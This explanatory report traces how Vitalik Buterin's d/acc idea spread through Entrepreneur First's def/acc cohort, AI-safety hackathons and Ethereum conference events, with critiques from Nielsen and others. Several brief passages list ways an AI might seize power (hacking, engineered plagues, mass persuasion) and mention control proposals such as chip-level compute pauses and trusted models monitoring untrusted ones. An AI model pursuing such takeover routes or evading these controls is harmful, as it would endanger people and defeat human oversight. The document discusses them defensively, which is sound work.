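# How Vitalik Buterin's d/acc spread among founders, funders and the Ethereum community

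## What d/acc means and how Buterin set it out, 2023 to January 2025

d/acc is a view about which technologies people should hurry along. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it in November 2023. Its supporters want faster progress in tools that help people protect themselves, such as air filters, vaccines and encryption, and they want those tools to work without handing more power to a government or a large company. The name is a variation on e/acc, short for effective accelerationism, whose followers want technology to advance as fast as possible without anyone choosing among its branches. Over the next three years founders, investors, conference organisers and donors took up Buterin's label, some with the whole idea and some with only a part of it.

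Buterin, a Russian-Canadian programmer born in 1994, conceived Ethereum in 2013. Ethereum is a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly, with no central operator. Fortune (2023), covering his essay the week it appeared, ranked Ethereum as the world's second most valuable blockchain and said Buterin's influence already reached well beyond cryptocurrency.

### The quarrel of late 2023

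In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause development of AI more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* presents e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022, as a counterweight to such demands and to broader public distrust of the technology industry. In October 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen expressed the movement's mood at length in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto".

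Then, in November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. A University of Edinburgh commentary noted that some board members had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to work out how to do the most good and funds much research on AI safety. Supporters of e/acc saw the dismissal as a coup by "doomers", their word for people who fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Fortune (2023) quoted the pseudonymous account "Beff Jezos", a leading voice of e/acc, urging companies to keep their boards friendly to e/acc.

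Buterin published *My techno-optimism* ten days after the dismissal (Buterin, 2023). He agreed with Andreessen that technology is valuable, pointing to a century of rising life expectancy in which even the world wars are only brief dips, and argued that delaying progress by a single decade would do very great harm. He disagreed with Andreessen about the direction of progress, which he thought mattered as much as its speed and would not be set correctly by the profit motive alone. He argued that the ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to restore it, and that solar panels became cheap after decades of concern about the climate had attracted engineers and public money.

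In both examples, people repaired the damage after it had become visible. Buterin also wrote that a hostile superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might leave no survivors. His best historical evidence is therefore weakest for the danger that worried him most, because there might be no one left to make repairs.

Many plans for safe AI would put a small group in charge of it, and Buterin was just as uneasy about that. The OpenAI board, five people acting on secret information, had just made that approach look bad. He had also run nine polls on social media asking whether people would rather see one body hold advanced AI alone for ten years or see everyone wait ten years. Delay won all nine. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, questioned the results two days later in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) because people who follow a cryptocurrency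 founder already tend to distrust central control.

### What the "d" stands for

In his 2023 essay, Buterin wrote that the "d" in d/acc could stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential. By January 2025 he had combined all four in one phrase, "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

*Defensive* refers to the balance between attack and protection. Some inventions make it easier to harm others and some make it easier to resist harm. Buterin argues for the second kind using examples from geography. Switzerland could keep a weak central government and hold frequent referendums partly because its mountains made it hard to invade, while the open Eurasian steppe produced conquerors. He wants technology to provide the kind of protection that mountains gave Switzerland. His argument relies heavily on these examples to link safety with freedom, though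 they are few and he chose them to fit.

*Differential* means developing protective technology faster than the dangerous technology it counters, so that the protection arrives first. Buterin took this idea from effective altruist writing on "differential technology development", and told effective altruists that d/acc re-branded it with more weight on liberal and democratic values.

*Decentralized* means that people should be able to protect themselves without relying on one large institution that could fail or turn on them. *Democratic* concerns who decides what is true or what counts as a threat. Buterin favours tools that draw on the judgement of many people, such as pol.is, software that looks for points of agreement between groups that otherwise disagree. He admitted that such tools do more to help well-meaning people reach decisions than to repel attackers, and that critics could fairly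 accuse him of shoehorning them into "defence".

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divided defensive technology into physical and digital. He split physical defence according to whether it deals with large things or small ones, the latter mostly meaning biology. He split digital defence into cyber defence, where reasonable people would agree on who the attacker is, and information defence, where they might not.

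For physical defence, Buterin ranked resilient supplies and infrastructure above anti-missile systems, arguing that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. For example, the satellite internet service Starlink kept Ukraine connected during the war with little equipment on the ground. Starlink also shows how parts of d/acc can conflict, because a town that uses it no longer relies on vulnerable cables but depends on one company.

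Indoor air filtering is the clearest example of biological defence. In an interview recorded in about March 2024 by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives advice on careers with social impact, Buterin imagined an engineered plague whose carriers each infect eighteen others. Filters that clear a room's air in about a minute, rather than the perhaps an hour it takes now, might cut that figure to nine or fewer even if nobody changed their behaviour. He chose these numbers as an illustration, and they don't come from an experiment. Filtering is appealing because it requires no lockdown or advance knowledge of the pathogen.

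His main cyber example is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. Someone could use the digital signature in their passport to prove that they are a unique citizen of a country without showing which citizen they are. A website could then keep out large numbers of fake accounts without collecting names. Residents of Zuzalu, a temporary community in Montenegro in 2023, used an early application of this kind.

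Buterin's model of information defence is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts. Users vote on the notes, and the software favours those that win support across the political divide, whereas a simple majority vote would favour whichever side turned out in greater numbers. The software gives each note a score for helpfulness and one for political leaning, gives each user a score for general friendliness and one for leaning, and searches for the scores that best reproduce all the votes. A vote explained by a shared leaning adds little to the note's helpfulness score. Buterin conceded to 80,000 Hours that users had complained of notes arriving a day late, after opinions had formed, and of organised accounts voting notes down during Russia's war on Ukraine.

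Classifying technologies as defensive or offensive is harder than a list of good examples makes it seem. Nielsen observed that many states with nuclear weapons call them defensive, and that a group can kill by withholding a vaccine, though that does not make the vaccine a weapon. Buterin accepted that some cases would be ambiguous, but compared this to the ambiguity of a word like "freedom", which people still find useful. That may be enough for a philosophy, but it is much less help to an investor deciding whether a particular company qualifies.

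### What is left if one part goes

Just over a year after the first essay, Buterin (2025), in *d/acc: one year later*, distinguished d/acc more sharply from related positions by removing one component at a time and describing what remained.

Without "defensive", d/acc is a decentralized e/acc. Buterin had already met people who called themselves d/acc but described their focus as "OFFENSE", and a larger, more moderate group who were excited about "decentralized AI" but treated protection as an afterthought. He argued that spreading dangerous tools widely may prevent one particular dictatorship, but that where attack is easy there is a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a strongman who offers protection and never leaves. Wide distribution also doesn't stop AI systems from displacing humans in general.

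Without its "decentralized and democratic" part, d/acc would mean safety through central control. The extreme case is a thought experiment in which everybody wears a device that uploads video and sound for machines to inspect. Buterin treated closed, secretive biotechnology as a much milder case of the same approach. He objected that the danger often comes from the centre, and used Covid as his example. The World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus spreads through the air, and compulsory measures provoked a lasting backlash. He added that government-funded laboratory research may have started the pandemic, though this is not established.

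Without the "acceleration" in d/acc, people try to make the world safe by slowing down technology or the economy. Buterin thought this would give up too much and would be unstable, because anyone who quietly broke the agreement would get ahead. He allowed that restraint sometimes works, and cited the limits on the spread of nuclear weapons as a success so far.

The test is strict, so a company that sells a good closed-source vaccine falls short on the middle component even though it accelerates defence. Buterin wrote that the leading projects in most d/acc fields, including vaccines and brain-computer interfaces, are proprietary. Much of what investors would naturally fund under the d/acc name will have the same shortcoming.

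In other respects, the same essay made the idea looser. Buterin added a second axis to his chart, running from "survive" to "thrive". He argued that the two kinds of work overlap, since cheap medical imaging, for instance, could help treat the after-effects of infection and also serve brain-computer interfaces. The d/acc label, which had begun with protection, could now also cover anti-ageing research and much else.

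### The objection from short timelines

The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that air filters and secure software take decades to spread, so if AI matches humans in about three years and far exceeds them three years after that, the defences will not be ready, and someone must also slow the dangerous work down. Buterin had already responded to this point in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said his own forecasts ranged from five years to five hundred, so it made sense to put some effort into every timescale. He also said long-term work helped people understand what they would be buying time for. His reply justified defensive projects but did not settle what to do if the five-year forecast proved right.

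In January 2025 he addressed the case directly, starting with his objections to existing proposals. A California bill, SB-1047, had applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a leading model for about $6 million. He also expected governments to exempt their own armed forces, which he considered the most likely source of a disaster.

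His first proposal was legal liability for harm that AI causes. He preferred to hold users liable, since they decide what a system does, and to extend liability to the companies that build and deploy models, because an individual user may be unable to pay for a catastrophe. He also suggested making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it to do great damage. Hospitals, laboratories and data centres would then have a financial reason to buy better security, which would encourage the development of defensive technology.

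If liability proved too weak, Buterin would support the capacity for a global pause that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment. Industrial AI hardware would carry a chip that needs weekly signatures from three major international bodies to keep the hardware running. At least one of the three would have no military ties. The signatures would work for all machines or for none, so that no government could shut down its rivals' machines while keeping its own running.

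He called both measures "temporary stopgaps", reasoning that a laptop can do what a supercomputer did about five years earlier. He proposed using the time gained to build defences, and matched each way an AI might seize power to one of his categories: hacking to cyber defence, an engineered plague to biological defence, and mass persuasion to information defence.

This is a more serious answer than the one Buterin gave in 2024, but it would give three institutions a joint veto over the world's large computers. That would concentrate power, even if the veto applied to everyone equally, and Buterin had warned against this in his first essay. The answer also depends on how much people could achieve in a year or two. Buterin asserted that a year of "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency. For readers who doubt this, most of the original objection still stands.

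### First readers

Before publishing the 2023 essay, Buterin consulted people on both sides of the quarrel. At the top of the essay he thanked, among others, Juan Benet, founder of the software company Protocol Labs, the economist Eli Dourado and the entrepreneur Vincent Weisser for comments on a draft. He also thanked Nate Soares, whose institute warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm. Commenting on the draft did not amount to endorsing it. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, said the essay might be the only text that both Andreessen and a well-known account devoted to AI doom had shared with approval.

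Buterin deliberately made d/acc broad. He ended the essay by listing existing creeds and telling followers of each why d/acc was compatible with theirs. He presented it as a more selective e/acc, a more pragmatic libertarianism, and a newer story for blockchain advocates to tell about their work. He told Wiblin that he had intended a middle path. This breadth also makes it easy for people to adopt the name without changing anything they do.

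Nielsen's notes were the most searching of the early responses. He admired the essay but thought it left open the central question of who would pay for safety. Safety benefits everyone, including people who contribute nothing, so markets supply too little of it. He pointed out that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. A day later he added a deeper worry about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. If such recipes exist, better defences would not be enough, and people would also need a way to avoid discovering them.

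Wiblin raised a related argument by the computer scientist Wei Dai, that AI will speed up research in every direction and that a single field in which attack beats defence might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Buterin replied that strength in one field can make up for weakness in another, as it often has in the history of warfare, though he granted that the transition could be rough. They disagree about whether some attacks would do damage that strength in other fields could not make up for, and past wars cannot settle this because humanity survived them.

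Buterin acknowledged that he had often heard the complaint about money. In his later essay, he looked to new ways of funding public goods, which are projects that benefit very many people who can't easily be charged for them.

### Word, event, programme, money

In the same interview, Buterin said that when he published a post recommending something in Ethereum, people would describe what they were already doing as a contribution to his vision. He put the result at perhaps 10% new behaviour and "90% re-narrativising existing behaviour". The same may be true of d/acc, and distinguishing four levels of uptake helps to judge whether it is.

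Using the word "d/acc" requires no commitment to defence, as the self-described supporters who favoured offence show. Holding an event takes a venue, speakers and some organising, and it can introduce people to one another. After a d/acc day at Devcon, Ethereum's main conference, in November 2024, Buterin reported that specialists from distant fields had taken a real interest in each other's work. However, he was assessing an event at which he was the most prominent speaker, and interest is not yet a finished product. Running a programme commits an organisation to choosing and supporting people for months, as the London start-up investor Entrepreneur First set out to do in 2024.

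*Money* is the hardest level to establish, because the amount matters less than whether the defensive work would have been funded anyway. For example, Balvi, Buterin's fund for open-source work against airborne disease, grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, two years before he named the philosophy.

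## Founders and investors adopt the term, from Entrepreneur First's 2024 cohort onward

On 20 May 2024, six months after Buterin's essay, the London start-up investor Matt Clifford, co-founder of Entrepreneur First (EF), announced a small cohort for founders working on a version of the idea. Founders could apply to join the cohort, which Clifford would run personally on the theme of "def/acc", short for defensive acceleration. EF, which also spells its name Entrepreneurs First, pays people to find a co-founder and start a company from scratch.

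In 2023 Clifford advised the British government on creating its AI Safety Institute, then took leave from EF to co-lead the negotiations for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November. When he returned to EF, he considered what he could do about AI in the private sector and decided to help people build defensive companies.

### The spear and the shield

*Introducing def/acc at EF* (Clifford, 2024) describes def/acc as building technology that protects people from the biggest threats they face. Its examples include pandemics, cybercrime, powerful AI and nuclear war. A society facing a dangerous technology can "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating it, or "strengthen the shield" by building better defences. Clifford called better defences "close to a free lunch" and thought they were worth having whatever one believes about regulation, which he did not argue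 against.

His main example, missile defence, is a difficult one. He had been reading Annie Jacobsen's *Nuclear War: A Scenario*, and remarked that it would end happily after a few pages if missile defence were better. Yet in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed by treaty to limit missile defences, partly because one side's defences gave the other a reason to build more missiles. Air filters come much closer to having no downside, since clean air in one country gives its neighbours no reason to arm.

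Most of the problems he set for founders concerned AI. He asked what technology a world with millions or billions of capable AI agents would need, and what tools governments would need against terrorists with far stronger hacking abilities. He wanted ways to keep a shared sense of reality when others try to mislead people, and suggested extending Community Notes, one of Buterin's favourite examples, to "everything". He also asked what could preserve human agency alongside powerful AI, and what could prevent, detect or soften another pandemic.

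Clifford recommended Buterin's essay and Nielsen's notes on it, and quoted a passage from Buterin. Under Buterin's test of removing one component at a time, def/acc as Clifford defined it is roughly d/acc without "decentralized and democratic". Clifford did not call for central control, and his question about human agency is close to Buterin's concerns, but he set no condition about who ends up holding the technology. An anti-missile system that only governments can buy would therefore count as def/acc but not d/acc. Clifford also expected governments to be customers, whereas Buterin considers their armed forces the most likely source of an AI disaster.

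Microsoft, the cohort's exclusive cloud provider, restored some of the missing language by including the preservation of "democratic values and open institutions" in its description of def/acc. But these are goals, and a founder could pursue them with a closed product that runs entirely on Microsoft's servers.

The omission suits an investor like EF, which makes money when its shares in a company become valuable. That usually requires the company to own something that competitors can't freely copy. It is harder to sell shares in open-source vaccines and home-made air filters.

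### What the founders were offered

EF usually starts with individuals who have no company. For the first 12 weeks they look for a co-founder and try out ideas while EF pays a stipend for their living expenses. In return, EF gets an option to invest at the end of that period.

If EF takes up the option, it pays $125,000 for 8% of the company, which values the company at about $1.56 million. It invests another $125,000 through a SAFE, a "simple agreement for future equity", which means it hands over the money now and receives shares later, normally when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. The two sides therefore don't have to agree yet on what a company a few weeks old is worth.

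EF's SAFE carries most-favoured-nation terms, so if the company later gives another investor a SAFE on better terms, EF can claim them too. If the next investor's SAFE converts into shares at a company value of no more than $10 million, for example, EF could adopt the same ceiling. Its second $125,000 would then buy at least 1.25% of the company on top of the original 8%, before later share sales dilute both.

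EF then works with the founders for another 12 weeks to prepare them for a seed round, usually a young company's first large fundraising from outside investors. The founders could choose to spend this second half in San Francisco.

These were EF's ordinary terms, so a def/acc founder received no more cash than a founder on any other EF programme. The def/acc programme differed mostly in the people involved. Clifford promised to advise every funded team himself. He planned a launch event on 30 May with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, and had recruited former Google head Eric Schmidt and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Kate Bingham, who had chaired Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, and Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also agreed to take part. Microsoft added up to $350,000 in credits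 for its Azure cloud service to start-ups in the cohort.

Clifford also made an exception to EF's usual practice by considering teams that were already building. He would take a very small number, and they would get the investment at the start instead of after 12 weeks. EF's money may have helped these teams survive or grow, but they had begun their defensive work without it. The programme's effect on the individuals is harder to judge. Some may have turned to defence because of the theme, and others may have already had a defensive idea and chosen the programme because it matched.

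### The companies

EF does not appear to have published a list of the cohort's companies, so the results are hard to check. In *hacking away at p doom* (2025), two EF interns writing as Prince and Josh credited the cohort with having "created companies building defensive technologies", but named none. As of November 2026, Clifford's own website had one sentence about the programme and did not link any particular company to it.

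Founders who joined on 2 September 2024, the last date for admission, would have finished the 24-week programme in mid-February 2025 and could have presented at Entrepreneur First's (EF's) demo day for investors that April. EF listed at least two dozen companies for the event, most of them working on products unrelated to defence, such as a tool for making video adverts, AI companions for children and software for processing returned shoes. Three of the companies, Mutable Tactics, HelmGuard and Parakeet Security, make products that Clifford's definition would clearly cover, but EF did not describe any of them as def/acc, and their membership of the cohort is unconfirmed. EF also did not use the term for any of the eleven companies in its January 2025 demo-day list.

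Mutable Tactics writes software that lets several military drones work as a team. A human operator sets the goal and the limits, and the software turns these into actions for each drone to carry out, even when it has lost contact or satellite navigation. This lets one person supervise several drones instead of flying one. As Martin (2026) reported in *Mutable Tactics closes pre-seed funding round to help military defence drones operate*, the company raised $2.1 million in March 2026. The space investor Seraphim Space led the round, and other backers included EF and the British government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund. Colin MacLeod, a former British Army officer, and Enrique Muñoz de Cote, a robotics specialist, founded the company in August 2024, just before the cohort began. The timing is consistent with EF having admitted them as an existing company, but doesn't establish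 that it did.

Whether Mutable Tactics' coordination software is defensive depends on who uses it and for what. EF said the company beat 75 teams in a Danish-Ukrainian competition to counter drones, which is a fairly direct form of protection, but the same software could help an army attack. The company stresses that officers keep control and can intervene at any time, but this doesn't rule out offensive use, because officers can also order attacks.

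HelmGuard is easier to classify and has moved further from Clifford's list of threats. For the April 2025 demo day, EF called it a "cybersecurity superintelligence platform" with pilots at financial firms and four late-stage deals. By September 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *HelmGuard Raises $7.3 Million for Agentic GRC and Security*, it was selling AI agents for governance, risk and compliance, the work of showing that a company follows its rules and manages its risks. The agents collect warning signs from a customer's systems and assess them continuously. The product also checks suppliers and the customer's AI agents, according to Vestbee's *HelmGuard raises $7.3M to automate risk and compliance with AI agents* (2026). Infinity Ventures and Frontline co-led the seed round, and EF joined it. The founders are John Daley, whom EF credits with the largest cybersecurity deal in Palantir's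 history, and Jack Miller, an AI researcher.

Parakeet Security sells protection for voice AI systems, which hold spoken conversations. In April 2025 Entrepreneur First reported that the company had six pilots, nine design partnerships and possible deals worth $250,000. It is unclear whether the company has since raised money or is still in business.

None of the obvious candidates works on pandemics. The closest is ChronosDx, a British company in the same demo-day group that is developing a chip to detect signs of disease in under 20 minutes. EF presented it as a general diagnostics business with two government grants, and it fits Clifford's question about pandemic detection only if that question is read broadly.

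LessWrong's *AI Safety & Entrepreneurship*, a reference entry on a forum where many people concerned with AI risk write, predicted this mixture. It expected EF's programme to produce a wide variety of start-ups. Some might reduce the risk of human extinction, and others might make autonomous weapons or diagnostic software that would generally not increase that risk but might not reduce it either.

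There is no sign that a second cohort ran. Microsoft had invited people to register interest in "future cohorts", but by 2025 EF was introducing Clifford at events as someone who "ran" def/acc. He later became non-executive chair of EF and took a job at Anthropic, where he leads its work with governments. The programme depended so heavily on his time and contacts that it would have been hard to repeat without him.

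### From start-ups to hackathons

The programme's name did better than the programme itself, reappearing in November 2025 on a series of hackathons, short competitions in which teams build a working prototype. The main organisers were BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, and Apart Research, which runs research competitions in the same field. Halcyon Futures, a non-profit and venture fund concerned with AI and resilience, sponsored several of the events.

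They had a trial run at EF earlier in 2025, when the interns Prince and Josh organised a 12-hour contest with BlueDot, which paid most of the cost. More than 160 people registered, and the organisers aimed for about 30 in the room. A dozen teams competed for £2,000 in prizes, and each had to build something that contributed to AI safety and could grow into a business that venture capitalists would fund. Clifford gave the opening talk. The event was publicised as EF's *AI Security Hackathon*, and "def/acc" appeared only in Clifford's list of past jobs. The interns had chosen "security" over "safety" to attract more people.

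The November events used the term in their names. BlueDot Impact's *DEF/ACC Hackathon* (2025), a one-day contest in San Francisco on 22 November, drew 156 people. Each participant received $400 in computing credits, and the organisers promised to help good teams turn their prototypes into companies. The judges included a security tester from OpenAI and the chief economist of a Washington think tank. For the three-day London leg, BlueDot Impact's *def/acc hackathon* (2025), the organisers advertised more than 70 builders, and more than 1,000 worldwide including those online. Halcyon also sponsored a New York leg under the same title.

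Smaller groups hosted local participants in Apart's competition. Trajectory Labs' *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon* in Toronto drew 26 people, AI Safety South Africa's *AISSA x Apart* drew 13, and a Montréal community group's *Defensive Acceleration Hackathon* drew five. Including San Francisco, the four sites that published a count had 200 people in total, so the advertised thousand must have included many online participants. The competition offered $10,000 in prizes, and the most promising teams could also win a paid trip to London for a week at BlueDot's incubator in December.

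Clifford's wording spread along with the name. The Toronto hosts invited anyone who thought "strengthening the shield is as important as blunting the spear", and the Montréal hosts defined def/acc almost exactly as he had, but left nuclear war out of the list of threats. BlueDot moved further from his version by suggesting some projects that matched the existing interests of AI safety researchers, such as using a trusted AI model to monitor an untrusted one and finding ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. Its other suggestions were closer to the original idea of a shield. They included screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can buy the parts of a dangerous virus, watching the environment for new pathogens, and rewriting old programs in a language that prevents common security faults. BlueDot also proposed tools that would let people check or share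 information without exposing private data, which restored a little of the decentralized side of d/acc that Clifford had dropped.

Much of this was already under way before anyone called it def/acc. Most of it was probably relabelling, as with the response to Buterin's Ethereum posts. The Toronto hosts also asked for policy briefs and forecasts of AI progress, which are not defensive technology in the ordinary sense. Some participants may have tried defensive work for the first time, but attendance figures don't distinguish them from the regulars.

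The organisers did not treat the name def/acc as essential. In April 2026 Apart and BlueDot joined Cambridge Biosecurity Hub to run a three-day contest on DNA screening, early warning of outbreaks and related tools. In *The AI × Biosecurity Research Hackathon*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Raldúa Veuthey and colleagues (2026) expected more than 100 teams to take part. The work would have fitted under def/acc, but the organisers named the event after its subject.

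### A name without an owner

Anyone can adopt either term, and Buterin had no way to stop people who favoured offence from calling themselves d/acc supporters. EF and BlueDot had somewhat more control, since Clifford chose his founders and the hackathons had judges, but only until the programme or the weekend ended. In *The d/acc Ecosystem*, written for the crypto grants organisation Gitcoin, Owocki and Schmachtenberger (2026) called for capital and also for vetting to identify which projects really reduce harm.

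Vetting would deal with false claims, but a deeper objection to relying on a philosophy is that it may not outlast its first followers. D/acc works only if people keep building technology that passes the test and giving social approval to others who do the same. Religions, markets and democracy have each lasted for centuries, but few ideas do. If later founders can earn more by ignoring the test, they may well do so. On this view, it would be better to leave them incentives to build defences than a culture that praises defence.

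Neither HelmGuard nor Mutable Tactics, the two companies with a public funding record, used the term def/acc when announcing its funding. Mutable Tactics had customers in governments that wanted more from their drone operators, and HelmGuard had customers in firms with compliance work to do. In both cases the label seems to have mattered less than the customer, as the objection predicts. But the defensive work continued without the label. HelmGuard still sells protection because customers pay for it, though it is a more routine kind than the one Clifford described.

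Regulation is part of the reason customers pay. Businesses buy compliance software largely because laws, regulators and large customers require them to show that they manage risk. In this market, rules create demand for defences, although Clifford presented the two as separate options. Buterin's proposal to hold owners liable when an AI hijacks their equipment relies on the same mechanism.

The decentralized part of d/acc has no such customer. A bank buying compliance software has little reason to require that ordinary people can inspect or run it, and a defence ministry has good reasons to forbid it. Founders would have to pursue decentralization almost entirely for social approval, and EF's version of the idea did not require decentralization. Two companies whose link to the cohort is unconfirmed are too little evidence to show how a culture will last over generations, but they suggest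 that founders will drop decentralization first.

Prince and Josh argued that impact is magnitude multiplied by direction, and that people in AI safety worry too much about direction and too little about magnitude, which venture capital can supply in quantities that donors can't. Their formula also implies that a company pointed the wrong way does more damage as it grows. When asked how a founder keeps the profit motive in line with safety, they admitted that "it is tough" and pointed to start-ups already trying. Apart Research had applied a stricter standard in 2024 in *Can startups be impactful in AI safety*, where its organisers looked for companies whose profit incentive was "completely aligned" with making AI safer. HelmGuard might meet that standard for the part of its business that checks AI agents, but Mutable Tactics would not, because its sales depend on armies wanting more autonomous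 drones.

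## d/acc events at Ethereum conferences and pop-up cities, 2024 to 2026

Ethereum's developers already travelled widely to meet one another, so Buterin's idea could spread through these meetings. In spring 2023, half a year before his essay, he helped gather about 200 people at a resort in Montenegro for two months. At the gathering, called Zuzalu, they lived and worked together and held talks on cryptography, longevity and AI. A chart from Zuzalu that Buterin reprinted in 2025 shows that people's forecasts for advanced AI differed widely.

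Other organisers copied the format, and their gatherings became known as pop-up cities. One of them, Edge City, set up in Chiang Mai in northern Thailand in autumn 2024, shortly before Devcon in Bangkok. The Ethereum Foundation's *Six weeks until Devcon SEA in Bangkok* (2024) suggested meeting at one of Chiang Mai's pop-up cities before travelling to Bangkok together.

### Temporary towns as testing grounds

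Buterin called crypto communities "particularly appealing incubators and testbeds" for d/acc tools that have to be tested by a group, which he thought included much of biological and information defence. Crypto users like trying new software, many share his suspicion of central control, and they meet in person. Only a group that shares meals and meeting rooms, for example, can find out whether air filters reduce the spread of colds.

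His example from Edge City was Cursive, an app that shows people which interests they share without revealing their other interests. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on data without decrypting it. In outline, each person's phone encrypts a list of interests, a computer compares the lists without being able to read them, and the users decrypt only the result. An ordinary matching service would hold everyone's full list and could leak or sell it.

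Cursive's encrypted matching app needs a group of users. But the pop-up city residents in Chiang Mai had chosen to spend weeks among cryptographers, so their willingness to use it is weak evidence of what a school or hospital would do. A health trial would have another problem, because one infected arrival could decide the result in a town of a few hundred people. Testing in a pop-up city can reveal that a tool is broken or annoying, but it is a poor way to measure how much protection the tool gives.

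Zuzalu took place before the name d/acc existed, and Buterin cited Edge City for using Cursive, a tool he likes, rather than for anything it did under the d/acc label. The firmest links to d/acc are personal. Janine Leger, a co-founder of Edge City, gave Buterin feedback on his January 2025 essay. She also helped lead a 90-minute Devcon workshop on building pop-up villages, but its title described the purpose as speeding up crypto adoption and did not mention defence.

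### Discovery Day in Bangkok

The first large event under the d/acc name was d/acc Discovery Day, held at Devcon on 14 November 2024. Devcon's *d/acc Discovery Day* page lists the organisers as Buterin, Vincent Weisser (who works on decentralized AI), and two people identified only as Tim and Juan. Community members planned the programme for this "community-led session", Devcon supplied a room, and a conference ticket covered entry. The organisers wanted the day to lead to new projects as well as conversations.

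The name "d/acc" still had no settled meaning. The organisers expanded it as "decentralized accelerationism", while the Ethereum Foundation advertised the same day as "defensive accelerationism". Buterin was trying to combine the two ideas.

Devcon's timetable for the day has 36 sessions in just under seven and a half hours, most of them talks of 7 to 15 minutes. After introductions by Buterin and the economist Eli Dourado, Juan Benet of Protocol Labs gave the first of five talks on neurotechnology, which includes devices that read or stimulate the brain. The next talks covered proof of personhood, which means showing online that you are one real person and not many fake accounts. The speakers' solutions rely on different kinds of trust. Worldcoin scans people's irises with its own device, a passport-based system relies on governments, and the community currency Circles relies on people vouching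 for each other. Before lunch, Jay Baxter presented Community Notes, and the economist Robin Hanson discussed futarchy, his proposal that voters choose a society's goals and betting markets pick the policies most likely to reach them.

The afternoon opened with two hours on disease, the longest block of the day. Alina Chan spoke about the problems of leaving laboratory outbreaks to scientists, Raina MacIntyre about unnatural pandemics, Louis Goessling about clean air, and Soham Sankaran about open-source vaccines whose contents outsiders can verify. Later talks ranged from reporting scams in Thailand to crypto's role in Ukraine's resilience. Buterin, Hanson and Dourado (2024) finished with a half-hour *d/acc closing panel*.

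Many of the speakers came from Buterin's existing circle. Dourado, Benet and Weisser had commented on the draft of his 2023 essay. Neither Nielsen nor Nate Soares, the AI safety figure among those early readers, was on the programme.

Buterin was delighted with the Bangkok event. He contrasted it with the long operas he had to watch in middle school, which bored him even though he knew he was supposed to appreciate them. People in Bangkok seemed to enjoy hearing about very different work, and he wrote that this alone showed the value of the idea. He was judging an event he had hosted, and he did not address the organisers' other aim, which was to start new projects.

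At Devcon in 2024, Justin Glibert of the cryptography group 0xPARC spoke about cryptography and an online space game. A year later, at the d/acc day in Buenos Aires, he helped present uCritAir, a small air-quality monitor. This is the sort of movement between fields that Buterin hoped for, and it gives his verdict some support, though Glibert may have become interested in air quality some other way.

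At the same conference, a nine-minute talk for beginners already used the name d/acc more narrowly. In *d/acc-eth*, Tuzun (2024) applied it to existential risks facing Ethereum itself and asked why the network needed a new organisation to reduce them. A project could fully succeed at this without protecting anyone who doesn't use Ethereum.

### From Berkeley to Buenos Aires

Four months later, on 13 March 2025, a similar event took place at the University of California, Berkeley. It was part of ETHSF (2025), a week of Ethereum events around San Francisco Bay. Berkeley RDI, a university centre for research on decentralized AI and blockchains, co-hosted it. The agenda in cryptoevents.global's *d/acc day @ UC Berkeley* (2025) lists 29 talks and two panels. At least nine of the speakers, including Buterin, had also appeared in Bangkok. Veronica Schrenk's talk, "Pop-ups, d/acc and you", connected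 the series with the pop-up cities.

AI featured more heavily at Berkeley than at any other stop whose talk titles survive, probably because of the co-host. Five talks and a panel had AI in their titles, and several were about ways to spread it widely or build an open economy around it. Two months earlier, Buterin had complained that many enthusiasts for decentralized AI paid too little attention to defence. He and the computer scientist Dawn Song were both on the Berkeley panel, whose title paired "decentralized" with "responsible".

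ETHTaipei, a conference in Taiwan, had another d/acc day that spring. The organisers, who publish their programmes under the name d/acc Day, listed the speakers but not their talk titles. Many of the speakers were local people who build civic or publishing tools, including Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, Max Wu, a co-founder of the note-sharing service HackMD, and Hsin-Chan Chen, the founder of the news project READr Mesh. Hsiao-Wei Wang, co-executive director of the Ethereum Foundation, also spoke.

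The Singapore day followed on 30 September 2025 at the ArtScience Museum. d/acc Day (2025) gave most speakers ten minutes. A host who goes by ml_sudo introduced speakers from familiar projects and local ones, including a government technologist on AI safety, a Panasonic employee on detecting deepfakes and a representative of a company that grows food in the city. Buterin spoke twice, the second time about open silicon (chips whose designs outsiders can inspect).

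The same host ran the next day's event, on 19 November 2025 in Buenos Aires, during Devconnect, the Ethereum Foundation's week of largely community-run events. Visitors could try some of the tools. The speakers included a cryptographer from the company Fhenix, an official from ARIA, the British government's research funding agency, and two engineers who explained in Spanish how open innovation could reduce food losses. Buterin moderated a panel on the difficulties of building hardware in the open.

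The organisers also changed their summary of d/acc. In Berkeley, Taipei and Singapore they had described Buterin's priorities as decentralization, defence and democracy. For Buenos Aires, d/acc Day (2025) replaced democracy with "democratized access". The new term is narrower because it concerns who can obtain a tool rather than who makes decisions, so a company can provide access by selling a cheap phone.

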